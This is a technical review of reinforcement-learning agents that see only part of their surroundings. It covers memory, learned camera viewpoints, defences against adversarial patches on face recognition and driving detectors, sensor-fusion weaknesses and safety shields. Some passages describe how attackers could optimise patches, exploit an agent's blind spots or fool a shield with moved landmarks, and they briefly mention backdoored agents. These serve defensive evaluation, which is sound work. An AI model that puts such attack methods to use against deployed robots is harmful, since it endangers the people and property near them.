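*HAVEN* (Chauhan, Conover and Bera, 2025) compared versions of a simulated robot that crosses a 20-metre square while staying out of sight of moving opponents. With a three-step history, the robot reached the goal in 97 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent without it, and its collision rate was 4 per cent rather than 20 per cent.

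This is weak evidence that memory helps. The paper describes the three-step input as three copies of the current features, which would contain nothing about the past. It also defines the collision rate as the share of runs that ended in a collision, yet one of the other methods has a success rate of 97 per cent and a collision rate of 52 per cent, which add up to more than 100. Two agents with LSTM memory reached the goal in only 5 and 30 per cent of runs, so adding memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to use it well.

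A better comparison comes from Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*. Their system, SUGARL, controls both a simulated robot arm and the camera that watches it. They trained it with an LSTM memory and with no memory, and obtained these scores (higher is better):

| Task | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 58.5 | 52.8 |
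| Opening a door | 266.9 | 243.3 |
| Fitting a nut | 108.6 | 37.9 |
| Lifting a block | 88.8 | 55.6 |
| Stacking blocks | 31.5 | 7.7 |

Memory improved results on all five tasks, by about 10 per cent for wiping and door opening and by a factor of four for stacking. However, each condition had only three training runs, and the LSTM also made the network larger.

Shang and Ryoo used a simpler memory for Atari agents that see only a small crop of the picture. The memory pastes the most recent crops together according to their positions. In a version without the system's reward for choosing good views, it raised the average score from 0.231 to 0.421, where 1 is the score of an agent that sees the whole picture.

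A picture pasted together from earlier views can be out of date. If a hazard moves after the agent looks away, the picture still shows it in its old place. Memory can also preserve the effect of a backdoor trigger that has left the view. A good test of memory would use pairs of episodes that differ in one early observation and look identical afterwards, with increasingly long gaps before the agent has to act. A second test would move a hazard after the agent has seen it.

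### Learning where to look

SUGARL uses one policy to choose the next move in the game and another to choose which part of the picture the agent sees next. Both policies use the same image features. In the Atari experiments, the second policy chose from 16 positions.

Using two separate policies makes the choice much simpler. In a game with 18 moves, they need only $18 + 16 = 34$ outputs, while a single policy would have to compare $18 \times 16 = 288$ combinations. With a 30×30-pixel view, the separate policies scored 0.810 and a single policy scored 0.222.

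Both policies learn from the same reward, which combines the game's reward with a penalty for uninformative views:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{game}} - \beta\,\bigl(1 - p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\bigr)$$

A third network compares the views before and after a move and predicts which move the agent made. The term $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct move. If the agent's figure is outside the view and four moves are equally likely, $p$ is about 0.25 and the penalty is $0.75\beta$. If the figure is clearly visible and $p$ rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to $0.05\beta$. The weight $\beta$ is the average game reward per step in a reference game, so the penalties can't outweigh the game's own reward by much.

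Shang and Ryoo tested the method on 26 Atari games. With a learning algorithm called SAC, the average scores on the same scale were:

| View | Share of the picture | SUGARL | Without the view penalty | Random views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 6% | 0.424 | 0.300 | 0.155 |
| 30×30 | 13% | 0.730 | 0.307 | 0.104 |
| 50×50 | 35% | 0.785 | 0.504 | 0.134 |

The penalty helped at every size. When the agents also received a blurry version of the rest of the picture, SUGARL with the DQN algorithm slightly outperformed the full-view agent, but these results come from only one million training steps. After five million steps, the full-view agent's score had risen to 4.1, and the agents with limited views were learning more slowly.

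In *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, Gilmour, Plotkin and Smith (2021) trained a simpler agent to play Pong while seeing one third of the screen at a time. It still reached the maximum score of 21. When it could choose between the left, middle and right thirds, it chose the right third, which contained its own paddle, 54 per cent of the time.

Such habits can create new blind spots. SUGARL's penalty favors views that reveal the agent's own movements, so it doesn't train the agent to watch for hazards elsewhere. The game's reward does so only if such hazards occur often enough in training. An attacker who knew where the agent seldom looks could put a hazard there, though neither study tested this.

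SUGARL assumes that the camera can move at every step, independently of the arm. Shang and Ryoo note that mounting the camera on the arm could create conflicts between the policies controlling them, and that moving a camera may be slow or resource-intensive. In their tests, a camera fixed to the robot's hand scored 233.9 for lifting and 73.0 for stacking, far more than SUGARL. A learned camera policy should therefore have to outperform well-placed ordinary cameras, and then be tested against an attacker who exploits its viewing patterns.

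### New viewpoints against adversarial patches

A patch for a single photograph has to fool the model once. If the camera can move, the same printed pattern has to work from many angles. The attacker therefore looks for the patch $p$ that causes the largest average error:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[L\bigl(f(A(o,p;s)),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the camera's position, $A$ adds the patch to the image $o$ as the patch would appear from $s$, and $L$ measures how far the model's answer $f$ is from the truth $y$.

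*Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence with two parts. A recurrent perception model combines each new image with its record of the previous ones and updates its answer. A second model uses that record to choose the next camera angle, for up to four steps. The researchers trained the system on patches of random noise, so it had no real attacks to memorize.

The original system chooses the view that seems most informative right away and often returns to angles it has already tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a successor to plan over 16 steps. With $L_t$ as the error after step $t$ and $\gamma$ as a discount factor, its reward is

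$$r_t = L_{t-1} - \gamma L_t$$

When the discounted rewards for $H$ steps are added up, the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t = L_0 - \gamma^H L_H$$

The total depends only on the first and last errors, so the camera can pass through an unhelpful view to reach a better one.

Both studies tested face recognition in simulation, with patches covering 8 per cent of the image. An impersonation attack makes the system mistake the attacker for someone else, and a dodging attack keeps it from recognizing the attacker. The table shows the success rates (%) of 3DAdv, an attack that optimizes the patch for different viewing angles, and of the strongest attack by someone who knew the defence.

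| Defence | Impersonation, 3DAdv | Impersonation, defence known | Dodging, 3DAdv | Dodging, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Original (2024) | 7.2 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 22.1 |
| Successor (2025) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 14.4 |

Accuracy without a patch was 88.9 per cent with no defence, 90.5 with the original and 89.0 with the successor. The drop from 22.1 to 14.4 per cent may be due to chance, because each test used only about 100 pairs of faces.

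For their informed attacker, Wu and colleagues optimized the patch against a broad range of possible camera movements, because calculating its effect through the real sequence would have taken too much memory. Yang and colleagues did calculate it through the whole sequence, and also attacked the two parts of the system separately. The original defence held up almost as well against these stronger attacks.

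Wu and colleagues also added the parts one at a time, which shows how much each contributed. The table gives success rates (%) for four impersonation attacks, of which only 3DAdv was designed for changes in 3D viewpoint.

| Defence | MIM | EoT | GenAP | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random views, no recurrent memory | 4.2 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 76.8 |
| Random views, recurrent memory | 18.1 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 30.8 |
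| Learned views, recurrent memory | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Same, also trained with noise patches | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

Combining random views was enough to defend against the first three attacks, and adding recurrent memory made the results worse. Against 3DAdv, memory more than halved the attack's success rate, and learned movement reduced it much further. Testing only with ordinary patches would therefore not have shown most of the complete system's benefit.

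The successor was less robust when classifying 3D objects with a patch covering 20 per cent of the object's front view. Attacks not designed for the defence succeeded 2 to 4 per cent of the time, but one designed to defeat it succeeded 29 per cent of the time. The attack success rate against the best competing defence was 45 per cent.

In a driving simulator, patches on the sides of vehicles lowered an ordinary detector's average precision from 81.0 per cent to between 28.5 and 38.9 per cent. With the successor, average precision stayed above 81 per cent. None of the four attacks in this comparison was optimized against the defence. A car in traffic also can't always move to a better viewpoint.

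At 30 images per second, 16 views take about half a second, as long as the slowest PatchCURE version needs for a single image. The system may also be wrong on the first view, and later views don't help a robot that has to act immediately. Tests should therefore report the error after each view, using printed patches and a camera that moves at a realistic speed. They should also restrict the camera's angles as both studies did, so that the agent can't just turn until the patch is out of sight.

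### Extra sensors and shared weaknesses

A second sensor helps most when it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 10 per cent of obstacles. If their failures are independent, only 1 per cent of obstacles will be missed by both. But if 2 per cent of obstacles lie below the view of both sensors, the robot will miss at least those, and an attacker can choose to use only obstacles of that kind.

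The rule for combining sensors determines what an attacker gains by controlling one of them:

| The robot stops if | An attacker who controls one sensor can |
|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an obstacle | Stop the robot with a false report |
| Both of two sensors report an obstacle | Hide an obstacle |
| At least two of three sensors report an obstacle | Do neither, if the other two are right |

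Stopping when either sensor reports an obstacle reduces the risk of collision but causes more unnecessary stops. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, the robot stops needlessly in about 2 per cent of them.

A learned policy may not follow any of these rules. If the camera alone was enough during training, the network may have learned to give the LiDAR little weight. The TurtleBot3 had 360-degree LiDAR, yet a printed patch that changed only its camera image usually made it move as the attacker intended.

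Software can also discard what a sensor measures. When Chauhan and colleagues moved their robot from a flat simulation to a 3D one, they projected its LiDAR measurements onto the ground, which removed the height of every object. They warn that this projection may fail where there are several levels or where an opponent can see over an obstacle.

A simple way to test whether a policy uses its LiDAR is to give it readings from a different scene. If its actions stay the same even when the readings show an obstacle straight ahead, the LiDAR offers little protection. Testers should also attack each sensor separately and then all of them together. Extra sensors add hardware and calibration costs, which are hard to justify if the policy ignores the readings.

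### Shields that block risky actions

A shield checks the agent's actions before the agent can carry them out. In Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, the shield keeps a set $B$ of all states the agent could be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set is

$$B' = \{\, s' : T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B,\ \text{and } O(s',a,o) > 0 \,\}$$

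This is the belief update without the probabilities. A state stays in the set if it is possible, however unlikely. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set and leaves the agent with a safe way to continue.

Suppose a robot is in column 2 or 3 of the top row of this grid. The two cells look the same, and the robot can move left, right or down.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
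|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Pit | Floor | Floor | Pit |
| Bottom row | Floor | Floor | Floor | Goal |

Moving left is fatal from column 2, and moving right is fatal from column 3. The shield blocks both moves, even if the robot assigns 99 per cent probability to one column. Moving down is safe from either cell, so the shield allows it. The robot can then move right along the bottom row until it sees the goal.

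If a wall is added between the two rows, moving left or right is still unsafe, and moving down only bumps the robot into the wall. The robot is safe but can't get anywhere, although one reliable observation of its position would reveal a safe move. If "down" were not an available action, the shield would have to block every action. Carr and colleagues point out that shields which only avoid hazards can cause such deadlocks.

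They therefore use shields that also keep the goal reachable. Such a shield would keep the robot from entering a position like this, but it can't help a robot that starts there. It also can't force the robot to go to the goal. The robot is certain to get there eventually if it keeps trying every allowed action, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

Carr and colleagues gave some agents the set $B$ of possible states as an extra input but no shield, and these agents still took unsafe actions. Agents with the shield were safe during training and often learned faster.

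### When the shield's model is wrong

The guarantee depends on a correct model of the hazards, the possible movements and the sensors, but not on exact probabilities. As *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) explains, changing the probabilities of the movements does not change which situations are safe, as long as the same movements remain possible. For a shield that only avoids hazards, the model may include movements that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do. A shield that also guarantees reaching the goal needs exactly the right set of movements.

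An attacker who changes the environment can use the shield to harm the robot. If the attacker digs a pit in the bottom row at column 2, the shield will still block left and right and allow only "down", so a robot in column 2 must move into the new pit.

False observations are just as dangerous. Suppose the model includes a red mark that is visible only from column 2, and an attacker moves the mark to column 3. A robot in column 3 sees it, so the shield removes column 3 from the possible states and allows the robot to move right, into the pit. A designer can make the model allow for false marks, but then seeing the mark no longer rules out any state, and the robot gets stuck more often.

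A correct shield could stop some backdoors because it checks the action regardless of how the network chose it. It should prevent a backdoored robot in LavaWorld from stepping into lava, if the shield gets reliable observations of its own instead of the altered ones. It would not prevent the agents in Colorful Memory from choosing the wrong object, because that action is safe.

The other main cost is computation. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible sets of states. For a robot in an 8×8 grid with fixed hazards, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, although many of these sets may never arise. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the work by dividing the environment into parts and computing a shield for each. Four quadrants of 16 cells have only

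$$4 \times (2^{16} - 1) = 262{,}140$$

sets between them, plus those needed for the cells just across each boundary. The paper reports safe agents in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods could handle.

A test in the designer's own simulator may use the same wrong assumptions as the shield. Testers should add hazards that the model lacks, move landmarks and disable sensors. They should count both collisions and episodes in which the robot gets stuck, because a robot can avoid collisions by never moving.
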